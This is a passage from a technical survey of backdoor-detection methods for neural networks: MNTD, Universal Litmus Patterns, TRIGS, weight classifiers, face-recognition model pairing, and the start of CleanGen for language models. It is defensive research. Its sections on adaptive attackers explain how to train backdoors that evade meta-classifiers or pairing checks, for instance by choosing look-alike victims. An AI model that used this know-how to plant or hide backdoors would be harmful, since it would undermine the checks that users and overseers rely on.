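over both the weights of the meta-classifier META and the queries x₁ to x₁₀. The sum runs over all the shadow models fᵢ. The label bᵢ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and L is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. Tuning the queries matters because backdoored and clean models give similar outputs on most inputs. It requires gradients through the shadow models, which the defender has because they trained them. The suspect only has to answer ten queries.

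MNTD therefore uses thousands of other models, but only to learn in advance how backdoored models generally differ from clean ones. Unlike model pairing, it never runs the suspect and another model on the same live input to compare their answers. It sends every suspect the same ten queries and scores the model as a whole. If a deployed network later misreads a stop sign, MNTD can't determine whether that sign carried a trigger.

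### Results on familiar and unfamiliar backdoors

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on images, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. Its AUROC averaged just over 97% across nine combinations of data and trigger type, with a low of 89.2% for film reviews. On CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers, MNTD scored 92.0%, while Neural Cleanse scored 53.7%, little better than guessing.

The shadow models don't have to be good at their task. On CIFAR-10 they classified only 39% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 61% for the suspect models. But some of them must be backdoored. A version of MNTD trained only on clean shadow models scored 61.6% on digit networks with patch triggers and no better than chance on those with blended triggers.

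A detector that learns from examples may recognize only the backdoors it learned from. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested backdoors and conditions that the shadow models didn't cover:

| What differed from the shadow models | AUROC, digits | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger shaped like an apple | 96.7% | 89.4% |
| Trigger shifts every class to the next one | 99.95% | 98.6% |
| Attacker alters a finished model without its training data | 99.99% | 98.9% |
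| Backdoor stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model | 99.1% | 92.8% |
| Shadow models learned from a different image collection (patch triggers) | 98.8% | 83.4% |

The second row is also a hard case for STRIP, because the attacker's answer depends on the source class. Xu and colleagues adapted STRIP to judge whole models and got 62.6% on digits and no better than chance on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since STRIP was designed to judge inputs.

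On networks that distinguish dogs from cats, AUROC fell to between 81% and 90% when none of the shadow models had the suspect's architecture. That experiment used only 640 shadow models, so a larger set might have done better.

Training the shadow models takes almost all of MNTD's computing time. On the digits, each took about 12 seconds on one graphics processor, and all 4,096 took nearly 14 hours. Judging a suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse, so MNTD takes less total time after about 860 suspects. That could suit a marketplace that checks many models for the same task, but not someone with one model to check. Training fewer shadow models saves time, and Xu and colleagues report good results with 256.

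An attacker who has the meta-classifier and the queries can add the meta-classifier's score to the training loss and keep it low while planting the backdoor. Models trained this way always evaded MNTD. In response, Xu and colleagues gave the meta-classifier new random weights, kept them fixed, and tuned only the queries. The attacker can train a model against a similar meta-classifier but doesn't know the defender's random weights. AUROC against this attacker averaged about 89% and was lowest, at 75.6%, for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

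### A good ranking without a usable threshold

A buyer checking a single model needs a score threshold as well as a detector with a high AUROC. Qiu and colleagues found that MNTD's published code sets this threshold at the median score of the test models. That works if the user has a batch of models and half of them have backdoors, which a buyer can't arrange. When they used the median score of the shadow models instead, every meta-classifier they trained had an accuracy between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing.

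The suspects' scores had shifted as a group. For one digit meta-classifier, the shadow models' median score was −4.69, while the median for the suspects with patch triggers and their clean counterparts was 15.70. The threshold was so far below most suspects' scores that MNTD presumably flagged nearly all of them, including the clean ones.

The ranking was also sensitive to how long the suspects had trained. In the original set-up, they had made four passes through their training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 suspects for eight passes, AUROC for patch triggers fell almost to 50%. For larger networks, it was 43.2% when all of them had 50 passes and 13.3% when the clean ones had 100. At 13.3%, a clean network scored higher than a backdoored one in most comparisons. The meta-classifier had evidently learned to respond partly to training length, which a buyer usually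 doesn't know for a downloaded model.

Qiu and colleagues, who include STRIP's first author, judged MNTD the least robust of the three detectors they examined. They also question whether its computing requirements make sense for someone who outsourced the training. They estimate that fully training one ResNet-50, a much larger network than MNTD's shadow models, takes about an hour, so a buyer with enough computing power for MNTD could train the network instead. This objection is weaker if the buyer lacks data rather than computing power, as Xu and colleagues assume. The 39% accuracy they report on CIFAR-10 shows what such a buyer could achieve alone.

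### Universal Litmus Patterns and their successor

*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) proposed nearly the same method as MNTD in the same year. Kolouri and colleagues also tune up to ten input images together with a classifier that reads the networks' outputs, though their classifier is simpler than MNTD's. A penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels keeps the images smooth. They suggest that each image becomes a collection of many possible triggers, so a backdoored network is likely to respond to something in it.

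All of their backdoors were one-to-one, the kind that defeats STRIP. They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and architecture, and tested the patterns on networks whose triggers had not appeared in training. With ten patterns, AUROC was about 1.00 on digits and CIFAR-10, 0.90 or 0.96 on traffic signs depending on the architecture, and 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Using random noise images instead of the tuned patterns gave an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.59 on every dataset except the digits. Checking a network took about 20 milliseconds or less. As with MNTD, an attacker who had the patterns and the classifier could evade detection.

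Later researchers couldn't reproduce these figures. Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (*TRIGS*, 2024) ran the published code ten times on the released networks and got an average AUROC of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on Tiny ImageNet. The cause is unclear, but a defender shouldn't count on the original results.

TRIGS learns from a population of models but uses white-box access to get more information from each one. For every class, it starts with a random image and follows gradients to produce one image that minimizes the network's score for that class and another that maximizes it. A planted trigger tends to leave marks in these images. In one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, for example, the marks appeared at the corners, where the attacker had put the trigger. A classifier learns to recognize such marks by training on images from clean and backdoored models.

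Hussein and colleagues report that TRIGS, using statistics computed from the images, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on Tiny ImageNet. They also tested it on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. There, TRIGS reached 0.94 with the full set of images, while two detectors that don't learn from a population of models scored 0.51 and 0.59. However, TRIGS had 500 clean and 500 backdoored transformers to learn from, all fine-tuned from the same original model. The triggers were small patches, so the experiment doesn't test TRIGS on newer kinds of trigger.

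### Reading the weights instead of the outputs

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also trains a detector on a population of models, but the detector never runs the suspect model on any input. It is a logistic regression that multiplies each selected weight of the suspect by a learned coefficient, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the model has a backdoor. The defender needs the weights, so this method isn't black-box.

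A network may have many millions of weights, too many for a classifier trained on perhaps a hundred models. Huster and colleagues therefore pick the 25 layers or other blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models, then keep the 1,000 weights in those blocks that individually separate them best. They used the same procedure in six rounds of the TrojAI competition, while most competitors tailored their detectors to each round.

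| Round | Task | AUROC, weight classifier | AUROC, best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Choosing actions in a simulation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Choosing actions in a simulation | 0.89 | 1.00 |

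Because the method needs no images or text, it carries over easily from one kind of task to another. But it compares weights by their position in the network, and two networks trained from different random starting weights can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights within each block by size. In a separate 2022 competition whose networks started from random weights, sorting raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs.

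Most TrojAI networks for images and text were instead fine-tuned from a common original, so their neurons already lined up, and sorting tended to lower the scores slightly. For these networks, Huster and colleagues subtracted the original's weights from the suspect network's before classifying it, which raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. This step compares the suspect network with a second model, but the result still depends on what the classifier learned from the rest of the population.

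The classifier did no better than guessing in round 13, the only round in the table where the test models differed substantially from the training models, including in their triggers. The best detector in that round searched for triggers. Huster and colleagues had more success with a smaller shift on pictures of clothing. They trained the classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with another. With sorting, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

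The method generally needs about 50 example models, some clean and some backdoored, that have the same architecture as the model being tested and otherwise resemble it. Competition entrants are given these examples, but someone who downloads a single model would have to train them and guess how the attacker worked. Huster and colleagues also suspect that a backdoor is harder to find in the weights of a network with much more capacity than its task requires, because the network can store the backdoor without changing much else.

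## Model pairing of two independently trained face recognition models

Model pairing needs only one other model, not a population of them, and the defender doesn't have to know whether that model is clean. Both networks process every photograph while the system is in use, and the system flags those on which their embeddings disagree. Unnervik and colleagues designed the method for face recognition, where a trigger search such as Neural Cleanse has no list of classes to work through.

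### How two networks' embeddings line up

Face recognition depends only on the distances between embeddings, so training doesn't determine what each number in an embedding stands for. Two separately trained networks produce embeddings of the same face that have nothing obvious in common, like two maps of a town that have different directions at the top and match once one is turned.

In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) tested whether something similar works for face recognition networks. They downloaded ten networks that differed in architecture, loss function or training data, with training sets of 500,000 to 17 million images. For each of the 90 ordered pairs, they ran 11,856 photographs through both networks and found the matrix that best turned the first network's embeddings into the second's. They then tested the matrix on 457,519 other images.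 In each test, they ran one set of photographs through the first network and the matrix, ran another set through the second network alone, and used the outputs to decide whether both sets showed the same person.

At a setting that wrongly accepts 1% of comparisons between different people, a single network recognized the same person 96% of the time on average. Two networks with a matrix between them did so 95% of the time, or 91% when the matrix could only rotate the embeddings.

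Some pairs matched poorly despite these averages. The less accurate network usually limited the pair's accuracy, and at stricter settings the simpler networks lost more accuracy when paired with complex ones. One strong network, trained on a random 10% of the identities at a time, matched poorly with three weaker ones, although a nearly identical network trained on all the identities matched well. A defender therefore can't predict how well two networks will work as a pair from their separate accuracies, and has to test them together.

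Ordinary image classifiers might agree only because they learned the same labels. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studied ten networks trained on ImageNet, all of which had learned the same classes. It also studied face recognition networks trained on entirely different sets of people, so shared labels can't explain the agreement between those.

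McNeely-White and colleagues also used the method on models they had no access to. Two participants in a US defence research programme gave them embeddings of the same pictures, but not the pictures. The researchers fitted a linear map to these pairs of embeddings and matched faces they had never seen. A defender likewise needs only the two networks' outputs to fit such a map.

### A theorem behind the linear map

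Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that under certain conditions a linear map between two models must exist. Their theorem covers models that compute the probability of an answer y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

In a face recognition network during training, f(x) is the embedding of photograph x and g(y) is a vector the network learns for person y. The sum runs over all people in the training set.

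Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every photograph. Take two people, A and B, and divide the probability of A by the probability of B. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives

(g(A) − g(B)) · f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B)) · f′(x)

Each choice of A and B gives one linear equation. If the embeddings have 512 numbers, 512 independent equations determine f(x) completely from f′(x), so the training set must include at least 513 people. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(A) − g(B), and L′ the matching matrix for the second network. Then

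f(x) = (L′L⁻¹)ᵀ f′(x)

The matrix in front of f′(x) doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map works for every photograph.

Real face recognition networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Two networks never give identical probabilities, and if they were trained on different people, their outputs don't cover the same identities. The theorem makes the linear map plausible, but the evidence that it works in practice comes from experiments such as those of McNeely-White and colleagues.

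The theorem's condition fails on a photograph containing the trigger if only one of the networks has the backdoor. The backdoored network gives a high probability to the victim and the other gives a high probability to the impostor, so there is no reason to expect the map to work on that photograph. Model pairing detects the backdoor by checking for this failure.

### The embedding translator

Unnervik and colleagues call one network the reference model and the other the probe model. Either one may have a backdoor, and the two can swap roles. An embedding translator, which is a single linear layer, maps the probe model's embedding into the reference model's space:

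e_trs = W e_prb + c

Here e_prb is the probe model's embedding, W is a matrix, c is a fixed shift and e_trs is the translated embedding. If both networks produce embeddings of 512 numbers, W has 262,144 entries. The two embeddings may differ in length, in which case W is rectangular.

To find W and c, the defender gives the same photographs to both networks and adjusts the translator to make e_trs point in the same direction as the reference model's embedding e_ref. The measure is the cosine similarity,

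cos(e_trs, e_ref) = (e_trs · e_ref) / (‖e_trs‖ ‖e_ref‖)

which is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss is the cosine similarity multiplied by −1, so minimising it maximises the agreement.

The training photographs don't need names, because the translator learns to match the reference model's embeddings. Unnervik and colleagues used FFHQ, a collection of about 70,000 unlabelled faces from Flickr. Training took about 100 batches of 128 photographs, or roughly 13,000 in total, and finished in seconds on one consumer graphics processor. Each pair of networks needs its own translator.

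They also describe a way to calculate the map directly, on the stricter assumption that one embedding space is a rotated copy of the other:

1. Scale every embedding to length 1. Write the probe model's embeddings as the rows of a table E_prb, and the reference model's as the rows of E_ref, in the same order.
2. Compute C = E_prbᵀ E_ref, which records how the numbers in one kind of embedding vary with those in the other.
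3. Use singular value decomposition to write C as UΣVᵀ. The matrices U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ only stretches.
4. Replace Σ with a matrix D that doesn't stretch. D has ones on its diagonal, except that the last entry is −1 if the result would otherwise be a mirror image. The rotation is UDVᵀ.

The transpose of this matrix maps in the opposite direction, so the defender gets both translations from one calculation. McNeely-White and colleagues measured a drop from 95% to 91%, which suggests that a rotation usually fits less well than an unrestricted linear map.

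Once the translator is ready, the pair's score for a new photograph is the cosine similarity between e_trs and e_ref. As with STRIP, the defender sets a threshold from the scores of clean photographs, and the system flags any photograph that scores below it.

### An example with two numbers per face

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The reference model gives Bruce Lee the embedding (1, 0) and Rowan Atkinson (0, 1). The probe model has learned the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, so it gives Lee (0, 1) and Atkinson (−1, 0). The translator has to turn the probe model's embeddings back, which it does with

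W = [0 1; −1 0], c = (0, 0)

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the matrix. W turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (−1, 0) into (0, 1), as it should.

For an ordinary photograph of Lee, the probe model outputs (0, 1) and the translator turns it into (1, 0). The reference model also outputs (1, 0), so the cosine similarity is 1. Without the translator, the system would have compared (0, 1) with (1, 0), got a similarity of 0, and raised a false alarm.

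Now suppose the probe model has a backdoor and Lee wears the trigger. The probe model outputs Atkinson's embedding, (−1, 0), which the translator turns into (0, 1). The reference model doesn't have this backdoor and still outputs (1, 0). The cosine similarity drops to 0, and the system flags the photograph.

The comparison would still work if the reference model had its own backdoor with a different trigger, because Lee's trigger wouldn't activate it. But if both models had the same backdoor for the same two people, both would output Atkinson's embedding and the score would stay at 1.

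With real networks, clean photographs score below 1 because the translation is imperfect. To simulate a perfect backdoor, Unnervik and colleagues gave each network a photograph of a different person. The scores were fairly well separated from those obtained when both networks received the same photograph, whichever network was the reference. This test does not show how closely real backdoors match the ideal case.

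### 29 backdoored networks

The experiments used two architectures, InsightFace and FaceNet. Unnervik and colleagues used InsightFace as downloaded and treated it as clean. Its makers apparently trained it on 42 million images of 600,000 people. Unnervik and colleagues trained the FaceNet models themselves on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of nearly 500,000 photographs of more than 10,000 people. Some of these models were clean and the rest had a one-to-one backdoor.

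For each backdoor, the researchers chose an impostor and a victim at random. As in BadNets, they added the trigger to copies of the impostor's training photographs and labelled those copies as the victim. The large trigger was a checkerboard on the cheek. The small trigger was a white square around a black pixel in the centre of the face.

Unnervik and colleagues then checked each network's overall accuracy, its attack success rate, and whether it still recognized the impostor and the victim without the trigger. They added the last two checks, which are unusual, because some networks had high accuracy and a high attack success rate but could no longer recognize the impostor or the victim under normal conditions. They kept a network only if it scored at least about 80% on all four checks.

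The large trigger was easy to plant, with an average attack success rate of 98.7% before this selection. The small trigger averaged only 39.4% and varied widely between networks, even with training extended from the usual 100 passes through the data to as many as 500. The selection left 23 FaceNets with the large trigger and 6 with the small one. Backdoored FaceNets were about 84% accurate on ordinary photographs, and clean FaceNets were about 86% accurate.

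### How many triggered photographs the pairs missed

The paper reports its errors in biometric terms, using "match" to mean that the two networks agree. A false non-match is a false alarm, where the pair flags a harmless photograph. A false match is a miss, where a backdoored pair passes a photograph containing the trigger.

The table gives the miss rates for pairs with at least one backdoored network. Each of the last three columns uses a different threshold, chosen to give the stated false alarm rate on clean FFHQ faces. "FaceNet (B)" is a FaceNet with a backdoor.

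| Trigger | Reference model | Probe model | Misses at 0.1% false alarms | Misses at 1% | Misses at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet (B) | 76.53% | 31.17% | 1.99% |
| Large | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet | 14.48% | 0.56% | 0.00% |
| Large | FaceNet (B) | InsightFace | 75.60% | 36.63% | 1.93% |
| Large | FaceNet | FaceNet (B) | 43.31% | 1.54% | 0.00% |
| Large | InsightFace | FaceNet (B) | 91.25% | 49.30% | 12.78% |
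| Small | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet (B) | 42.88% | 12.24% | 3.61% |
| Small | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet | 47.40% | 11.10% | 4.22% |
| Small | FaceNet (B) | InsightFace | 80.03% | 33.16% | 4.88% |
| Small | FaceNet | FaceNet (B) | 36.96% | 13.21% | 4.43% |
| Small | InsightFace | FaceNet (B) | 77.17% | 32.38% | 6.55% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the ten miss rates average 22.13%, and the worst pair misses almost half of the triggered photographs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the average is about 4%. Unnervik and colleagues consider the strictest threshold unusable because its miss rate often exceeds 50%.

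Pairs of two FaceNets did much better than pairs of FaceNet and InsightFace. When one of the FaceNets was clean, they missed only 0.56% or 1.54% of the large triggers at the 1% threshold, depending on which network was the reference. Two networks with the same architecture and training data probably agree more closely on clean faces, so a smaller disagreement is flagged. But such pairs are also the least independent. A buyer who wants networks from two different suppliers is more likely to get a pair like FaceNet and InsightFace, which missed between 32% and 49%.

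In the rows with two backdoored FaceNets, each network had a different backdoor. The pairs still detected most triggered photographs at the 1% threshold, which supports the claim that neither model has to be clean. The second backdoor made hardly any difference with the small trigger, but with the large one, misses rose from about 1% to 31%. The paper does not explain this increase. Perhaps both networks had become sensitive to a checkerboard on the cheek, though for different people.

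### What clean pairs did with the same photographs

A trigger should not affect a pair without a backdoor, since neither network has learned to respond to it. Unnervik and colleagues checked this by giving the triggered photographs to such pairs, for which any flagged photograph is a false alarm.

| Trigger | Reference model | Probe model | Flagged at 0.1% threshold | Flagged at 1% | Flagged at 5% |
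|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | FaceNet | InsightFace | 0.00% | 4.17% | 31.10% |
| Large | InsightFace | FaceNet | 0.00% | 2.01% | 26.85% |
| Small | FaceNet | InsightFace | 0.00% | 1.67% | 29.17% |
| Small | InsightFace | FaceNet | 0.00% | 0.00% | 13.33% |

At the threshold that flags 5% of clean FFHQ faces, these clean pairs flag between 13% and 31% of the triggered photographs. So the low miss rates in the last column of the earlier table are partly due to pairs flagging many of these photographs even without a backdoor. For example, with InsightFace as the reference and the large trigger, the backdoored pair flags 87% and the clean pair flags 27%. The gap is still large, but only part of the 87% is evidence that the backdoor was active.

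The extra false alarms have two possible causes. The checkerboard on the cheek hides part of the face, and the two networks may handle that differently. Or the photographs may be harder, since the threshold was set on high-quality pictures from FFHQ while the triggered photographs came from CASIA-WebFace. The evidence suggests the second cause, because the small trigger hides very little, yet with FaceNet as the reference it produced almost as many false alarms as the large one (29% versus 31%). The false alarm rate on the same people's photographs without the trigger would settle the question, but the paper does not report it.

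If the photographs are the cause, a false alarm rate measured on one collection may be several times too low for another. An airport would have to set its threshold with pictures from its own cameras.

The clean-pair results also don't include a pair of clean FaceNets, so it is unclear how much of the FaceNet pairs' excellent performance on large triggers is due to the backdoor, and how much to a strict threshold that would make a clean pair flag the same photographs.

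### Ten triggered photographs in 10,000

Suppose a border control system processes 10,000 photographs, 10 of which carry the trigger for a backdoor in one of its two networks. At a 1% false alarm rate and the average miss rate across the ten backdoored pairs, the system would flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless photographs and about 8 of the 10 triggered ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be real.

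| False alarm rate | False alarms | Triggered photographs caught | Triggered photographs missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 7% |
| 5% | 500 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 2% |

Moving from the 1% threshold to the 5% threshold catches about two more triggered photographs and adds 400 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the response each alarm requires. 500 checks in 10,000 may be acceptable if an officer only has to look at the traveller and the passport, but even 100 are too many if every alarm takes the system out of service for an investigation.

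These assumptions favor the system. Ten triggered photographs in 10,000 is a lot for an attack that needs one particular person to show up with the trigger. With only one triggered photograph, less than 1% of the alarms at the 1% threshold would be real. If ordinary photographs at the border set off alarms as often as the triggered CASIA-WebFace photographs did in clean pairs, there would be about 200 false alarms at the 1% threshold and 2,500 at the 5% threshold. A system without a backdoor would produce these false alarms too.

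According to Unnervik and colleagues, the two embeddings behind an alarm can identify both people involved, since one network's embedding matches the impostor and the other's matches the victim. The photograph probably shows the trigger. An investigator could start with flagged photographs that the networks match to two different people in the database, because a blurred picture of a stranger is less likely to match anyone.

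### Whether better backdoors are easier to catch

Unnervik and colleagues suspect that imperfect backdoors limited the method's performance. They think that the more closely a backdoored network reproduces the victim's embedding, the more it will disagree with the other network, so model pairing may work best against the most successful attacks.

In one of two pairs whose embeddings were examined closely, the trigger moved the impostor's translated embeddings towards the victim's, as the attacker wanted, and most of the triggered photographs had low scores. In the other, the network no longer grouped the victim's photographs together properly, and the trigger moved the impostor's embeddings away from the victim's. That backdoor had passed the four checks but didn't really work in open-set use. The checks had measured success in choosing among the people in the training set, not in producing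 embeddings close enough to be accepted as a match.

A triggered photograph that gets past the pair counts as a miss even if it doesn't make the impostor look like the victim, in which case the attack has failed. The relevant figure is the share of successful impersonations that the pair misses. It may well be lower than the 22% average miss rate, but the published results don't give it.

The effective backdoor also changed the impostor's embeddings even when the trigger was absent, so the two networks disagreed somewhat about ordinary photographs of that person. A defender might treat repeated alarms about the same traveller as an early warning, or dismiss them as the usual errors.

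The main results give the hypothesis little support. If it held, pairs would probably miss the large trigger less often than the small one, because the large trigger was much easier to plant. The average miss rate was lower for large triggers at the 5% threshold (3.3% against 4.7%) but higher at the 1% threshold (23.8% against 20.4%). The large trigger was much easier to catch than the small one in pairs with a clean FaceNet, but harder in pairs with InsightFace. The comparison is confounded because the selection had removed the weakest small-trigger backdoors. A better test would measure how often each of the 29 networks accepts the impostor as the victim and compare that with how often the pair catches the backdoor.

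The reasoning also has a gap, because an attacker only needs to come close enough to the victim's embedding for the system to accept a match. If the system in the two-number example accepts a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more, the attacker could train the backdoor so that Lee's triggered photograph has the translated embedding (0.66, 0.75). Its similarity to Atkinson's embedding is 0.75, so the system accepts Lee as Atkinson. Its similarity to Lee's real embedding is 0.66, so the pair's score is 0.66 rather than 0.

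The attacker can make the backdoor even harder to detect by choosing a victim who resembles the impostor. If their embeddings are 60 degrees apart instead of 90, a triggered embedding can lie 41 degrees from the victim's and 19 degrees from the impostor's. The system still accepts the match, but the pair's score rises to about 0.95, and many clean photographs might score lower. Unnervik and colleagues chose their impostors and victims at random, so their results don't cover an attacker who picks look-alikes or aims for the edge of the acceptance range.

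The hypothesis is therefore reasonable for attackers who don't know about the second network and make their backdoor as strong as possible, but an attacker who expects a second network has a reason to make the backdoor weaker.

### Costs and limits of a pair

An alarm means that at least one of the networks may have a backdoor, but it doesn't show which. If the defender trusts one network, the other is the suspect. Otherwise, Unnervik and colleagues suggest adding a third network to find the one that disagrees with the other two. They also suggest translating in both directions and combining the scores. The direction of translation noticeably affected detection in some pairs. With the large trigger, the pair of InsightFace and a backdoored FaceNet missed 36.6% of triggered photographs in one direction and 49.3% in the other, at the same 1% threshold.

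Both networks have to run on every photograph. The translator adds almost no computation, since multiplying by a 512-by-512 matrix takes a few hundred thousand operations, while the networks that McNeely-White and colleagues tested need between 1.2 and 13.4 billion each. Pairing therefore adds roughly the computation of the second network, much less than STRIP adds by making 10 to 100 additional predictions with the same network. But a user who runs only a small network, for example on a door lock, may not be able to run a second one.

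A weak second network also harms detection. It makes more mistakes on difficult photographs, so clean scores spread out. Keeping the same false alarm rate then requires a lower threshold, which lets more triggered photographs pass. McNeely-White and colleagues found the same limit when they used two networks to recognize people.

The method needs access to the embeddings but not the weights, so a commercial service that reports only "match" or "no match" doesn't provide enough. Unnervik and colleagues say it doesn't need clean data either, but their experiments used clean faces both to train the translator and to choose the threshold. In practice, this requirement is mild for face recognition because the faces don't need labels and a public collection is unlikely to contain the impostor wearing the trigger.

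Comparing two models' embeddings also wouldn't reveal a backdoor elsewhere in the system. Many face recognition systems use another network to check that a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed picture or a mask. Unnervik and colleagues point out that this network could have a backdoor as well.

The paper doesn't test a simpler way to use two face recognition networks. When a traveller claims to be Atkinson, each network could compare the live photograph with Atkinson's passport photograph in its own embedding space, and the gate could open only if both found a match. The clean network would reject Lee, and the system wouldn't need a translator. It would have to process the passport photograph with both networks, or store two embeddings for everyone in a database. It would also turn away more honest travellers, because either network could wrongly reject them. The translator,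 however, can check a photograph before anyone has claimed an identity. Comparing the two methods would show whether this advantage justifies the translator's errors.

### Unnervik's thesis and the untested cases

Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, presents model pairing alongside a detector that inspects FaceNet's weights before deployment. This detector learns what the weights of clean networks normally look like and flags a network whose weights don't fit. Its AUROC was 1.0 when the attacker had changed only the last layer. When the attacker had fine-tuned an additional layer, its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.78 in the parts of the network that remain in use after training. To build the detector, the defender also had to train 135 clean networks on the original training data.

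That experiment used the same checkerboard and white square as the pairing experiments. Its figures aren't directly comparable with the pairs' miss rates, because it tested whole networks, while a pair checks individual photographs. Unnervik acknowledges that model pairing, like other run-time methods, can never prove that a network is free of backdoors. If a pair has raised no alarms for a year, it may be clean, or the attacker may not have used the backdoor yet.

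The thesis suggests getting the two networks from different supply chains. Unnervik and colleagues didn't test two networks with the same backdoor, so they didn't measure how similar the backdoors must be before the pair fails. For instance, two backdoors with the same trigger and victim but slightly different patterns might partly activate each other.

Their experiments also cover only one-to-one backdoors and digitally added patterns. The method should work for real stickers or glasses too. It should also work for all-to-one backdoors, because the networks would disagree in the same way. They compare model pairing with STRIP and other detectors by what each requires, without running them on the same attacks.

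The experiments cover only face recognition. Unnervik and colleagues suggest that the translator might also work for closed-set classifiers with different lists of classes, since these networks produce similar vectors just before their final layer. If the classifiers have the same classes, Unnervik notes, the defender can compare their top answers directly. For example, if two traffic sign networks disagree about a stop sign with a sticker on it, the defender can see this without a translator.

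## Checking a suspect model against a trusted second model

If the defender trusts one of two models, a disagreement between them is evidence that the other has a backdoor. A trustworthy model is hard to get, since a defender who could easily train a good one wouldn't need the suspect model. In *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by training only the last part of a second image classifier. In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) check a language model against another that the same attacker hasn't tampered with.

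### A second classifier on the suspect's own features

Fu and colleagues have in mind a user who paid someone else to train a network and kept some clean, labelled images that the attacker never saw. They divide the network into a feature extractor C, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a decision part G, which turns those numbers into a class. Their hypothesis is that C learns to detect the trigger and G learns to give the attacker's answer when C detects it. The method has four steps:

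1. Run the clean images through C and record the features.
2. Train a new decision part G′, usually a small network with two hidden layers, to predict the correct labels from these features.
3. For each class, fit a novelty detector to three summary numbers: the sum of the features' absolute values, the length of the feature vector and its largest entry. It flags an image whose numbers lie far from those of the clean images.
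4. When a new image x arrives, pass it only if at least one class's novelty detector accepts it and G′(C(x)) = G(C(x)).

The suspect model, G, classifies a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The trusted model, G′, was never trained on the sticker paired with that label, so it should classify the image as a stop sign, and the disagreement raises an alarm.

The clean set had about 5,000 images each for digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 11,547 for the YouTube faces and 25,000 for ImageNet. These sets were 2% to 14% of the size of the training sets, whereas BAN's tests used 1%. The table shows the error rates for eight of the backdoored networks.

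| Images | Trigger | False alarms | Misses, novelty detector alone | Misses, second classifier alone | Misses, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixel pattern, shifts each class to the next | 3.1% | 100% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Digits | Background pattern | 10.7% | 34.4% | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Traffic signs | White box | 4.5% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Traffic signs | Square in varying positions | 5.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0% |
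| Traffic signs | Photo filter | 4.4% | 98.1% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Box and circle together | 9.0% | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.1% |
| YouTube faces | Sunglasses | 11.6% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| YouTube faces | Lipstick | 11.3% | 94.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

The second classifier, G′, caught most of the triggers but failed on the box and circle, where it gave the same answer as the backdoored network on 94.3% of triggered images, even though it was trained only on clean ones. The shared feature extractor had probably already made these images look like the target class, which wouldn't have happened with a fully separate network. The novelty detector caught nearly all of these images because their features were unusual in size.

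Both parts missed most images with the photo filter, and the attack still succeeded 69.6% of the time. Adding random noise to the clean images before training G′ and the novelty detector reduced the attack's success rate to 7.75%. The noise also lowered accuracy in most of the other networks, for example from 88.0% to 84.5% in the network with the sunglasses trigger.

Fu and colleagues report much higher miss rates for STRIP, including 10.3% for the sunglasses and nearly 100% for two of the traffic sign triggers. But they set STRIP's false alarm rate at 3%, while their own detector flagged 11.6% of the clean photographs in the sunglasses test. Part of their detector's advantage in that test may come from the extra false alarms.

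The method also depends heavily on the amount of clean data. Halving the clean set, which had only nine photographs per person, raised the attack success rate under the defence from 1.5% to 20.7% for the white box and from about 0.1% to 37.6% for the box and circle. For the sunglasses, the attack still failed, but accuracy dropped from 88.0% to 76.4%. On ImageNet, with 25 clean images per class, the defence cut the attack success rate to 12% and accuracy from 72% to 63%.

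### CleanGen compares the probability of each token

Two good chat models can answer the same question in different words, so comparing their finished texts would raise constant false alarms. CleanGen makes the comparison earlier, while the suspect is writing. At each position a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and Li and colleagues compute the suspicion score

s = P(token) / P_ref(token)

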